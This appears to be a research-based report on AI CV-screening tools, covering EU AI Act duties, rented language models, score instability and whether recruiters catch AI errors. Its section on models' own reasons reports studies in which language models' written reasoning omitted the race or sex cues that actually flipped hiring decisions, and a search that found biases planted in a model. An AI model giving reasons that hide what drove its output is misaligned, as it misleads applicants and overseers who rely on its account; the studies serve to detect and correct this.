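The ranking tool's 84% accuracy measures only agreement with past recruiters. A more complex model might reach 86% by learning that one recruiter disliked career changers, which would make it worse at finding good accounts clerks.

Some past decisions are also easier to predict than others. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) trained one model on initial screening decisions and another on hiring managers' decisions. The second model was less accurate, because the managers had learned things in interviews that were missing from the data. A vendor could therefore advertise a higher accuracy figure by predicting the earlier, less informed decision.

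A model trained on the decisions of several recruiters can do better than any one of them if each is inconsistent in a different way. Training on all their decisions can average out some of the inconsistency, though not a preference that they share.

Supervisors' ratings are closer to what the employer wants to know, but they exist only for people it hired. In the example, the employer will eventually learn how only two of the 400 applicants perform. If it has always rejected people with long employment gaps, its ratings cannot show whether such people would have done well. Ratings can also reflect who got the best assignments or who gets on with the supervisor.

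Even good selection methods predict job performance only moderately. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) estimated a correlation of 0.42 between structured interviews and job performance, the highest of the methods it compared. At that correlation, interviews explain about 18% of the variation in performance between workers. With so much left unexplained, a model that gains 0.01 of AUC at predicting past invitations is unlikely to select noticeably better workers. Rudin and colleagues also expect this kind of noise to produce many models that perform almost equally well. Better information, such as a work sample, could plausibly help more than a more complex model of the same CVs.

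### What the Act requires

The AI Act does not ban opaque models, and its wording implies that some providers will use them. Article 14(4)(c), on interpreting the output, mentions "the interpretation tools and methods available", a phrase that would be largely pointless if the Act required every model to be directly interpretable.

Articles 13 to 15 make an opaque model harder to justify than an interpretable one. A scorecard nearly satisfies Article 13 on its own, while a neural network also needs explanations that accurately reflect how it works. A scorecard also makes oversight under Article 14 easier, because recruiters can more easily correct a score when they can see its parts.

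Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, not the highest possible one. A provider may therefore give up a little accuracy for a model that recruiters can understand, but high accuracy does not excuse a provider from Articles 13 and 14. Article 15 also requires consistent performance. A scorecard gives the same result for the same inputs until someone changes it, whereas a language model may rate the same transcript differently on two occasions.

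Article 9 requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. If a provider has tested a readable model that predicts as well as its opaque one and still sells the opaque one, an authority could argue that it left an avoidable risk in place. No authority has yet made this argument, and it is weaker if the opaque model is more accurate or treats groups more equally.

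| | Readable model | Opaque model with post-hoc explanations | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A scorecard uses data from the application form | A neural network turns the whole application into a score, and SHAP supplies reasons | A language model extracts skills from the CV or interview, and a scorecard adds up the points |
| Use of free text | Only what people enter in fields | Full | Full, but limited to the chosen skills |
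| Reasons for a score | Exact | Approximate and possibly wrong | Exact for the sum, uncertain for each rating |
| What a recruiter can check | Every input and the arithmetic | The inputs, and the effect of changing them | Each rating against the CV or transcript |
| Main weakness | Misses evidence outside the form | A plausible reason may be false | A wrong rating looks like a fact |

Some combinations of models lack these advantages. *Integrating SAINT with Tree-Based Models* (2026) fed a neural network's internal representation of employee data into boosted trees to predict who would leave. The combination did not generalise better than the separate models, and SHAP could explain its predictions only in terms of the internal representation, not features such as pay or tenure. A hybrid is useful when people can understand what one part passes to the other.

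Another kind of hybrid uses the opaque model only during development. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes an earlier system, GAMformer, in which a large pretrained model estimates the curves of a GAM in a single step. People can read the curves without understanding how the large model found them, but someone still has to test whether they predict well.

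For a tool that uses only form data, the provider should start with an additive model or scorecard and justify anything more complex with a measured improvement, preferably on job performance. For CV text and interviews, a hybrid is usually better, because without language models the provider would have to ignore relevant evidence or return to keyword counts. But the scorecard cannot correct a bad rating. If the language model gives lower communication ratings to people who speak with an accent, the final score will be unfair even though the scorecard adds up the ratings correctly.

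## Recruitment tools built on third-party language models

A hybrid tool of this kind needs a language model, and a recruitment software firm usually rents one from a larger company instead of training its own. The firm then has to document, test and explain a tool whose most important part it cannot inspect. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) studied this arrangement with a bank's developers and compliance staff. They divide the route from CV to decision into five stages: parsing, representation, scoring, shortlisting and the human decision.

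### A CV's route through the tool

Parsing turns the CV file into structured data such as job titles and dates. It is the easiest stage to check, because anyone can compare the extracted data with the CV. It is also worth checking, because its errors carry over into later stages. If the parser misses the end date of one job, the tool may record an employment gap that never existed.

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, made several CVs for each invented candidate, varying the wording, layout, polish and quality of the extracted text. They discarded any version that changed the candidate's qualifications. Across six set-ups with open language models, the decisions still shifted with presentation, and set-ups that were good at identifying stronger candidates were not necessarily consistent across versions of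 the same candidate's CV.

At the representation stage, the tool converts the CV and the job description into a form it can compare. The simplest method is keyword matching, which lists the words in each text and usually gives rare words more weight. If the job description lists "accounts payable" and the applicant wrote "paid supplier invoices", the tool finds no match.

Embeddings largely solve that problem. An embedding model converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The tool then scores the applicant by cosine similarity, which measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction:

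$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

If each text were represented by only two numbers, a job at (3, 4) and a CV at (4, 3) would have a cosine similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and no single number stands for "bookkeeping" or "seven years".

A large language model can also do the parsing, representation and scoring in one step. The software firm sends it the job description, the CV and an instruction such as "rate this applicant from 0 to 100", and gets back a number, often with a paragraph of reasons.

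| Scoring method | What a person can inspect | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | Every matched word, its weight and the sum | Nothing, if the provider discloses the weights |
| Embeddings | Both vectors and the similarity calculation | What the numbers mean, and which lines of the CV mattered |
| Direct scoring by a language model | The instructions, the CV, and the score and text that come back | How the model got from the CV to the score |

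Shortlisting is easy to inspect with all three methods if the tool keeps every score and the cutoff. The human stage is visible only if the log records it.

Punzi and colleagues count even open models, whose weights (the numbers learned in training) anyone can download, as opaque, because people still cannot follow the calculation. But the software firm can at least run its own tests inside an open model and keep a copy of it.

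### Who is responsible for the rented model

The software firm is the provider of the ranking tool, so it has to ensure that the whole tool complies with the Act, including the parts it rents. The company that supplies the language model has separate, lighter duties as the provider of a general-purpose model. If that company also sells its own hiring tool, it has both sets of duties.

*How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) argues that bias can come from the way components interact. Suppose a parser leaves the dates blank on CVs in unfamiliar formats, which are common among applicants trained abroad. The language model treats the blank dates as missing experience and takes off a few points, so some of these applicants fall below the employer's cutoff of 70 and are rejected. Each company could test its own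 component and find nothing seriously wrong.

They go further and say that even if all the companies cooperated, no single one could see enough to audit the combined system. That seems too strong for a tool that one firm hosts entirely. The firm could run test CVs through the whole tool, using the employer's cutoff, and measure who gets rejected. If the test revealed a problem, the firm might not find out which component caused it, but it would know that it should not sell the tool in that state. The argument is more convincing when the employer has connected a parser from one vendor to a ranking service from another.

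### What the supplier must disclose

Article 53 of the Act requires the supplier of a general-purpose model to give documentation to firms that build on it. Annex XII sets the content, which Punzi and colleagues describe as high-level information on the model, its development and the origin of its data. The supplier must also publish a summary of its training content. A longer list in Annex XI covers the training methods and the reasons for the main design choices, but the supplier has to provide that information only to the AI Office and national authorities. Article 53 also protects the supplier's intellectual property and trade secrets.

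The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which the European Commission published in 2025, adds a standard form for this documentation. The form largely follows the two annexes, so it gives the software firm little extra information. The Code is voluntary, and a supplier that does not sign it can show compliance in other ways.

The software firm therefore cannot fill in parts of its own technical file under Annex IV:

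| Part of the file | What the software firm can write | What it may be unable to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Design (item 2) | Its instructions to the model, its scoring rules, and why it chose this model | Why the supplier trained the model as it did |
| Data (item 2) | Where its test CVs came from | How the supplier selected, cleaned and labelled the training texts |
| Testing and accuracy (items 2 and 3) | How the whole tool performs for different groups | Whether the model had already seen the test CVs in training |
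| Changes (item 6) | Its own versions, and those the supplier announces | Changes the supplier does not announce |

How serious these gaps are depends on how one reads Annex IV. It requires the provider to describe how it used and integrated other companies' pre-trained systems, and to give details of the training data "where relevant". A provider could argue that it only has to explain its own use of the model. This is reasonable for the model's design choices, which the provider did not make. It would be a poor excuse for not knowing how the tool treats women and men, because the provider can measure that without the supplier's help.

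To close the gaps, Article 25(4) requires the software firm and its supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the firm needs to comply. The AI Office may recommend voluntary model terms for these contracts, but Punzi and colleagues report that it has not yet published any. A start-up has little chance of negotiating special terms with one of the largest AI companies, so it may have to choose its supplier based on the standard terms each one offers.

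### A toolkit of 488 questions

Punzi and colleagues turned Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV of the AI Act into HR-RAI, a free checklist for firms that build recruitment tools on third-party models. It has 94 requirements, each split into 1 to 22 questions, for a total of 488 questions. Developers answer with evidence such as test reports, and compliance staff judge whether the evidence meets each requirement. In the paper's scenario, the firm uses the third-party model without further training, so the data questions in the published excerpt concern test data.

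The worked example covers one function, the matching score, and uses one question for each article and for Annex IV. Question 10.2.d.2 covers which features of a candidate the firm assumes will predict job performance. The firm could answer by removing one feature at a time from a set of CVs and recording how the scores change. For the ranking tool, that test would reveal the penalty for employment gaps, and the firm would then have to explain why it thinks a gap predicts poor work. Question 15.4.7 covers whether errors in third-party systems could cause faults. Suitable evidence includes version control and a fallback for when the supplier's service fails or changes.

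The example also shows what a firm could add with an open model, such as an analysis of feature importance or details of intermediate scoring steps. With a closed model, the firm often has to rely on the supplier's model card, a short public description of the model.

The questions are specific and useful, and a firm that worked through them would probably find problems it had missed. But they do not specify how much evidence is enough. Answering them at 15 minutes each would take one person about three weeks, and many would take longer because they need a new test. Punzi and colleagues developed the toolkit without job applicants or civil society groups and have not yet tried it in a user study. It also omits the fundamental rights impact assessment that the Act requires of some deployers. One question refers to Article 10(5) for sensitive data, so users should also check Article 4a, which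 the 2026 amendment added.

### The same CV, a different score

A language model can give the same CV different scores, because it normally chooses each word partly at random. Developers used to limit this by setting the "temperature", which controls the randomness, to zero. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a study of bias in anonymised CVs, did so and found minimal variation in small-scale checks.

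That option is disappearing for some newer models. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) tested two OpenAI models that do not accept a custom temperature when they reason before answering. Each model scored 572 unchanged CVs for 11 jobs seven times. The models picked a level on each of seven criteria, such as required skills and seniority, and a fixed formula combined the levels into a score from 0 to 100.

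| Model | Typical variation in a CV's score (standard deviation) | Top-five places that differed from the average shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.1 points | 30% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.4 points | 18% |
| JEV | 0.5 points | 3% |
| Laya | 0 | 0% |

With GPT-6.1 Sol, about one of the five places on a shortlist depended on which run the employer used. Ties at the cutoff explain part of this variation. The method was a hybrid, in which the model produced ratings and a fixed formula added them up, so the result also shows that using a fixed formula does not make the total stable.

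JEV and Laya are "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Laya gave identical results every time, but it was hardly better than chance at separating suitable from unsuitable CVs, with an AUC of 0.52. The other three models scored between 0.63 and 0.65 on the same public dataset, which is also unimpressive. An employer should therefore ask for evidence of accuracy as well as consistency.

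If the ranking tool's scores varied as much as GPT-6 Luna's, and the variation was random and followed a bell curve, an applicant with an average score of 68 would reach the cutoff of 70 in about 31% of single runs. Averaging seven runs would reduce that chance to about 10%. At the prices Ul Haq and colleagues paid, scoring 400 applicants seven times would cost about $2 with GPT-6 Luna and $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol, so cost does not justify relying on one run.

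The variation also affects explanations. In the adequate letter, the employer told the applicant that removing the employment gap raised the score from 62 to 71. With this much noise, two runs of the same CV would differ by nine points or more about one time in eight. The employer would have to run both versions several times before it could attribute the difference to the gap.

### When the supplier changes the model

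Scores can also change when the supplier replaces the model. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), a study of CV screening, three OpenAI models reached different final judgements on 39% of CVs. GPT-5.2 gave lower average marks than its predecessor, GPT-5.1, especially for content and structure. If the ranking tool switched from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 and the employer kept its cutoff at 70, fewer of the same applicants would probably pass.

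The software firm can reduce this risk by requesting a fixed, dated version of the model and rescoring a standard set of CVs before it switches to another. It should log the exact model version, because "4.2.1" identifies only its own software. But suppliers eventually retire old versions, and the firm has no copy of a closed model, so nobody can then rerun the application that scored 62. The firm can keep a copy of an open model, which is a considerable advantage for a tool that rejects people.

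It is unclear when a new model counts as a substantial modification, which would require the firm to repeat its self-assessment. Sharma and Molamohammadi complain that the rules on hiring tools treat systems as static and give no guidance on gradual changes. The Commission planned to publish guidelines on substantial modification during 2026, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. Replacing the model could arguably also end the exemption for older tools, which lasts only until their design changes significantly.

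### The employer with a chatbot

If an employer pastes all 400 CVs into a general chatbot instead of using the software firm, it may take on the provider's duties under Article 25(1)(c) because it has given the chatbot a new purpose. *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), a post on the law-firm blog Data Protection Report, applies this rule to off-the-shelf generative AI and to an agent that an organisation creates to sift CVs. If so, the employer would need a technical file, a quality management system and a self-assessment.

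However, the rule applies only if the chatbot was not already high-risk. DLA Piper (2026) reads the European Commission's draft guidelines as in effect presuming that broadly marketed systems are high-risk unless their makers exclude high-risk uses. It also notes that many makers mention HR and recruitment in their marketing. On that reading, the chatbot's maker is the provider and the employer is only a deployer.

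An employer that is a deployer has to follow the instructions for use, but the maker may not have written any for hiring. If the maker has clearly ruled out high-risk uses, the employer becomes the provider and takes on the heaviest duties, but Article 25(2) frees the maker from handing over documentation that would help the employer meet them. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may clarify the boundary between deployer and provider.

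*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites anecdotal evidence that some recruiters use chatbots without their employer's permission. The paper tests how well unmodified models choose between two CVs. When one candidate had all the other's relevant qualifications and more, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better candidate 96% of the time, but many of the models scored below 95%. When the candidates were equally qualified, the models often picked one anyway, although they were allowed to abstain. This matters in real hiring because many applicants near the cutoff are about equally good.

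### Can anyone trust the model's own reasons?

A chatbot can readily generate an explanation of its scores that usually sounds sensible. Many models also generate written reasoning before they answer (a "chain of thought"). An employer's letter to a rejected applicant has to give the reasons that actually produced the score. The model's text may not give those reasons, so the employer cannot simply copy it into the letter.

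Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested language models for hiring bias using real CVs from IT workers. They changed only the signs of race or sex, such as the name, and asked the models whether to interview the candidate. All the prompts warned against bias. In a simple version of the task, the models treated the groups almost equally. Adding realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10%, led to differences in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black over White candidates and women over men.

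Karvonen and Marks read Claude 4 Sonnet's stated reasoning on 63 CVs for which changing the candidate's race or sex had reversed the decision, and found no mention of race or sex. Asking models for reasons also did not reliably prevent bias. In one setting, the bias disappeared when the models had to reason first, but it returned when they were told to accept only the top 10%.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) broadly confirmed the result with an automated search. One language model suggested features that might influence a decision, and the software created pairs of CVs that differed in that feature. It reported a hidden bias if the feature changed decisions significantly but the tested model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. On the same collection of CVs, five of seven models had a hidden preference for women, and five had one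 for candidates whose names or affiliations were associated with Black people. The effects were smaller than in the earlier study, about three to five points. One model also favoured people who spoke Spanish, which the job did not require.

One weakness of the search is that a language model wrote the altered CVs and may have changed more than intended in some of them. But when Arcuschin and colleagues planted secret biases in a model on a loan task, the search found 85% of them.

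Grok 4.1 Fast's answers mentioned race and sex far more often than the other models' answers did. For one feature related to race, the rate was 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. These mentions make Grok's reasoning more informative, but they don't prove that race or sex influenced its answers, since some of them described the person's background as irrelevant.

The newest of these models dates from late 2025. In two current models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, Ul Haq and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of sex, ethnicity or origin on average scores or ranks. This is encouraging, but random variation could have hidden small effects. Their prompts also used a fixed scoring guide and left out the company details that had brought out bias in Karvonen and Marks's study. Current models may therefore not have the same biases as those of 2025. The study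 does not contradict the earlier finding that models' reasons are unreliable, because it did not examine the reasons the models gave.

Asking a model about its attitudes cannot replace testing its decisions. In *BiasLab*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models in 12 languages whether they agreed with statements about work. All ten favoured the view that candidates with an employment gap are equally capable. A model could agree with that statement and still take nine points off such an applicant's score.

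A recruiter can still use the written reasons as a list of things to check. If one of them is that the applicant has no bookkeeping certificate, the recruiter can check the CV and correct any mistake. The employer should rely on reruns, not the written reasons, for the letter.

### Correcting the bias inside the model

Since warnings in the prompt had failed, Karvonen and Marks changed the model's internal calculations. At each layer, a language model represents the text it is processing as vectors. They ran a model on invented scenarios, such as hiring and credit decisions, that differed in the person's race or sex, and averaged the vectors for each group. The difference between two averages gives a direction, *u*, that corresponds to the attribute *d*. Then, while the model processed a real CV, they moved every vector *v* to the midpoint *b* between the two groups along that direction:

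$$v' = v - \sum_{d}\bigl(\langle v, u_d\rangle - b_d\bigr)\,u_d$$

The term in angle brackets measures how far *v* lies along the direction. If texts about men average 3 on the scale for sex and texts about women average 7, the midpoint is 5. CVs at 6.4 and 3.2 both move to 5, so the model can no longer use that direction to tell them apart.

This reduced the differences in interview rates to less than 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually to less than one. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a university's alumni network, which deleting names would not have removed. The side effects were mostly small. On a general knowledge test, three of the four models lost about one percentage point or less, and the fourth lost 3.7.

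The correction covers only the attributes for which someone has found a direction. Karvonen and Marks tested two sexes and two racial groups, mostly without detailed job descriptions. A European employer would also need to consider age, disability and the ethnic groups relevant in its country. The correction and tests of the finished tool cannot replace each other. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) changed models' hiring rates by shifting an internal direction for expertise, and found that tests of outputs often understate the distinctions a model makes internally. A tool that passes one test may therefore behave differently when an employer adds its own company description.

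Most software firms that rent a closed model cannot use this method, because it requires access to the model's internal vectors. The supplier could apply it for them, but neither Article 53 nor the Code of Practice requires it to. To make the correction itself, a firm needs an open model, and it would have to show that the model still assesses CVs well afterwards.

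## Whether human overseers catch errors, and whether explanations help

A firm that cannot remove a bias from its rented model depends partly on recruiters to catch the effects. Experiments suggest that recruiters are a weak safeguard when they review candidates a few at a time. Their choices shift towards the people the AI favours, even when they know it discriminates. Explanations increase recruiters' trust in the AI more reliably than their ability to spot its mistakes. The most encouraging results come from recruiters who read many CVs and could search for candidates themselves.

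### Following a biased recommendation

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the United States to screen CVs for 16 occupations. In each of four rounds, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Two CVs belonged to White men and two to Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and all four were about equally good. The fifth man was unqualified. Participants got no advice in the first round. In the others, they saw recommendations from a simulated AI that had no racial preference, a moderate one or a severe one. The moderate preference either matched what the researchers had measured in three real language models or reversed it.

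Anyone who picked three of the four qualified men had to favour one group. The table shows how often the AI and the participants favoured the White candidates.

| AI's preference | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: people | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| None | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate, for White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
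| Moderate, against | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe, for White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe, against | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

When the AI was moderately biased, people's choices did not differ significantly from its recommendations. When it was severely biased, they resisted a little but still followed its recommendations most of the time. A low opinion of the AI gave limited protection against its bias. When the AI severely favoured non-White candidates for high-status jobs, even participants who called its advice poor were about 45% less likely to favour White candidates than they had been without the AI.

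Some participants took an implicit association test before screening, and the rest took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status, and some employers use such tests in bias training. Taking it first shifted choices away from common stereotypes by about 13%. None of the follow-up comparisons was statistically significant, so the result justifies further research but not buying a training course.

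The experiment measured agreement with the AI and the effect on each group, not the quality of individual decisions. When candidates were equally good, following the AI was a reasonable way to choose between them. Participants saw each level of bias only once, so they could hardly have detected moderate bias. They were online volunteers, and professionals might be more careful.

### Professionals who ignored much of the advice

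In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) did test professionals, recruiting 1,411 people who worked in HR or banking in Italy and Germany. The researchers, mostly from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, had already asked members of the public to add up numbers for five minutes and trained two models to predict who would do well. The "generic" model used gender and nationality, while the "fair" one left them out. Each HR professional then chose between two applicants 12 times, and earned more if the person they hired had solved more sums. The bankers did a similar task with loans.

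The researchers told professionals who used the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, with plus signs beside "male" and minus signs beside "female". The professionals followed this model just as readily as the fair one.

The professionals often did not follow the AI's advice. Even when it clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe this as algorithm aversion, a tendency to disregard a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. But the generic AI still changed who got chosen. Professionals without an AI favoured women, while the generic AI led to discrimination against women and against Italians. The fair AI removed the preference for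 women.

An overseer can therefore reject much of an AI's advice and still pass on its bias. The generic model strongly favoured men, so its advice mostly pushed decisions towards them, whereas people presumably disagreed with it for varied reasons. Even a small effect in one direction adds up over thousands of decisions.

It is harder to explain why Wilson's volunteers followed the AI so much more closely than the professionals did. One likely reason is that the volunteers compared equally qualified candidates, while the professionals compared people who differed in education, income and interview score. If so, an AI's advice influences decisions most when candidates are otherwise similar, as many near a cutoff are.

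The experiment's task, adding up numbers, is a poor substitute for a real job, and the professionals never saw a CV. Everyone who had an AI also saw its explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether the explanations made any difference. But openly displaying the AI's weight on gender was not enough to stop people using it.

### Recruiters at work

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) is a study of real recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. The recruiters look for people to contact about a vacancy. Before they search the CV database, an AI tool gives them a list of 100 candidates, which they can check or skip. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 vacancies and divided the rate at which women were selected by the rate for men, so a result of 1 means equal rates.

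| Candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| AI's top recommendations, where recruiters checked the list | 0.710 |
| People they contacted from that list | 0.791 |
| People they then found and contacted through their own searches | 0.876 |
| Everyone they contacted for those vacancies | 0.854 |
| Everyone contacted where recruiters skipped the list | 0.813 |

The first two rows are the best evidence that people can reduce an AI's bias, because they cover the same vacancies. The last two rows are a less reliable comparison because recruiters chose when to use the AI, often based on how difficult the vacancy seemed. The combination may therefore have done better than people alone because the mix of jobs was different.

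How the recruiters reduced the gap is unclear. Jobindex hides names, photos and gender, so the recruiters could not simply add more women. The ratio rose with closer attention, from 0.734 for candidates whose summaries the recruiters saw to 0.783 for those they clicked on and 0.854 for those they contacted. Careful reading may have corrected some of the AI's mistakes. However, a ratio closer to 1 does not prove that the choices were better, because it compares candidates with everyone in the database, not just with people qualified for the job. Jobindex also does not know who was hired.

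These recruiters had much more scope than the employer's recruiter in the hypothetical case, who had only a list that the tool had already sorted. They saw an average of 106 candidates per vacancy and could find people the AI had missed.

### When overriding makes hiring worse

A recruiter who often overrides the AI is not necessarily a good overseer. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service jobs. The firms introduced a test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire anyone they liked. New hires then stayed about 25% longer, which mattered to the firms because half of their workers left within about 99 days.

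Each time a manager hired a lower-rated applicant, Hoffman and colleagues counted one exception for every higher-rated applicant who went unhired, then divided the total by the largest number possible. Suppose five green (higher-rated) and five yellow (lower-rated) applicants compete for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and one yellow. Three greens go unhired, which makes three exceptions. Hiring three yellows would have left all five greens unhired and made 15 exceptions, so the exception rate is 3/15, or 20%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

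Managers with higher exception rates hired workers who left sooner. An increase of one standard deviation in the exception rate was associated with about 6% less time in the job. Hoffman and colleagues also looked at applicants who were passed over for someone rated red but were themselves hired in a later month. These applicants stayed 12% to 14% longer than the red applicants chosen before them. Managers did not seem to be accepting shorter stays in return for more productive workers, because exceptions were not linked to higher output per hour.

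The researchers could not see job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would wrongly appear to have overridden the test. They also warn that a manager's own judgement may be worth more in skilled jobs.

The result supports deferring to a test that predicts something the employer cares about. The hypothetical ranking tool predicts only whom past recruiters would have invited, so there is much less reason to think a recruiter who overrides its score is wrong.

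### Explanations that people like but misread

In *Explained, yet misunderstood*, Kalff and Simbeck (2025) tested explanations on 410 HR managers in Germany. All the managers first saw a recruitment dashboard that ranked applicants without explaining why. Each then saw a version with one kind of explanation: the important features, a "what if?" counterfactual, or the general criteria the model used. They rated each dashboard on qualities such as trustworthiness and usefulness. They also answered "yes", "no" or "you can't tell" to five statements about it, such as that the person in second place had more suitable skills.

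All three explanations raised the ratings by 0.2 to 0.3 points on average, but the gains were not significant among managers who rated their own AI literacy as low. The results for understanding were different. The table shows the average number of correct answers out of five, before and after the explanation was added.

| Explanation | Low AI literacy | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35 |
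| Counterfactual | 2.93 → 2.36 | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| Model criteria | 2.73 → 2.17 | 2.68 → 2.20 | 2.48 → 2.04 |

The model criteria made managers feel better informed but lowered their scores in every group. Counterfactuals significantly lowered the scores of managers with low AI literacy and did not clearly help anyone. Only the list of important features significantly raised scores, and only among managers with high AI literacy.

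That gain may partly reflect an unusually low starting score. The group began at 1.98, little better than the 1.67 expected from guessing, while the other two high-literacy groups scored 2.29 and 2.48 on the same dashboard. A rise to 3.35 would be substantial even from 2.48, so the list probably helped, but by less than the gain shown in the table.

In all three experimental groups, the managers who rated their own AI literacy highest understood the dashboard worst when it came without explanations. Kalff and Simbeck suspect these managers were overconfident. Asking who feels comfortable with AI is therefore a poor way for an employer to choose overseers.

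The study measured trust and understanding, but not whether managers picked better candidates or caught wrong rankings. Its result for counterfactuals does not show that they are unsuitable for rejection letters, because an applicant wants to know what would have changed one decision, while a recruiter has to compare many people.

### When explanations reduce overreliance

*Show me the evidence* (2026) defines overreliance as accepting an AI's output when it is wrong, or leaving a decision to the AI when that is inappropriate. An explanation reduces overreliance only if people reject more of the wrong advice, and it should do so without making them reject more of the right advice.

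In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people given written explanations followed correct AI advice in 74.6% of cases, compared with 69.9% without explanations. They overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases, compared with 40.0% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations improved overall performance because people agreed more often with the AI when it was right, but they did not help people notice when it was wrong, as an overseer is meant to do.

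Other experiments have found that explanations help under some conditions. Wilson and colleagues cite research that found explanations more valuable for difficult tasks, and note that the type of explanation often matters. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes an earlier study in which causal explanations helped people recognise that an AI was unreliable. People also questioned its decision more when a visual explanation contradicted a written one. But when the decision was right and the explanation was flawed, most people tried to make sense of the explanation instead of doubting it.

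Explanations probably help most when a recruiter can check them against the CV, as with a missing bookkeeping certificate. "Employment gap: minus 9" is harder to use because the recruiter can confirm that the gap exists, but the explanation doesn't help them decide whether it should count. Similarly, the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study could see that gender affected the grade, but in follow-up interviews participants said they needed more guidance on when to override the AI.

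### What recruiters say about their own control

For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 recruiters in the United States who used generative AI. Most said that they made the decisions and that AI only handled minor tasks. Yet they also described using it to write job descriptions, interview questions and scoring guides, and to summarise what candidates had said. Surati and colleagues call AI an "invisible architect" because it shapes the material recruiters base their decisions on.

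One recruiter moved applicants approved by an AI agent to interview "almost blindly", but still felt in control because she was responsible for the result and had given the agent its instructions. Another put AI summaries of interviews in candidates' files for the hiring manager, and said people very rarely went back to the transcripts. A director described a team that used an AI-written scoring guide without noticing that its seventh item did not belong there. A recruiter who carefully checks every score against such a guide may still apply the AI's mistake.

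Several recruiters worried about losing skills. One early-career recruiter did not want to become unable to do her job without ChatGPT. Better AI may add to the problem. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did better with lower-quality AI, apparently because high-quality AI made them pay less attention.

The interviews show that an overseer's confidence is poor evidence of oversight, but they cannot show how common any of this is. Only 19 of the 560 people the researchers contacted on LinkedIn took part, and all 22 participants already used generative AI.

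### What might make oversight work better

Surati and colleagues suggest that recruiters explain their reasoning before they see the AI's output. This should reduce the score's influence on their first impression. The employer in the example could do this in the five-hour sample review described earlier by hiding each score until the recruiter has assessed the application.

None of these hiring studies tested the method, and the recruiters behind the Danish results worked in the opposite order. The method could also replace one bias with another. Some recruiters interviewed by Surati and colleagues responded to AI-polished applications by relying on gut feeling and "vibe checks". The recruiter should therefore assess each applicant against written criteria for the job.

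Employers could also plant test cases. In the study by Wilson and colleagues, participants picked the unqualified man in 345 of 2,300 rounds, or 15%, although the AI never recommended him. This shows that people miss obvious problems when they have four minutes, but it tested their attention, not their resistance to bad advice. A better test would give a strong fictional application a score of 55 and see whether the recruiter overrode the score. The employer would need many such cases, pooled over several rounds, because a recruiter who caught six out of ten could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from 26% to 88%. Recruiters should know that the employer uses test cases, and the purpose should be to improve the process, not to punish individuals.

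More time seems necessary, but there is little direct evidence on how much. Wilson and colleagues gave everyone the same four minutes. Kaya and Bogers suspect that busy periods, when recruiters spent less time on each vacancy, explain some of the monthly variation in their results, but they did not test this. Reducing the number of applications per recruiter is more likely to work than setting a minimum time on each page, which would be easy to enforce but which recruiters could easily wait out.

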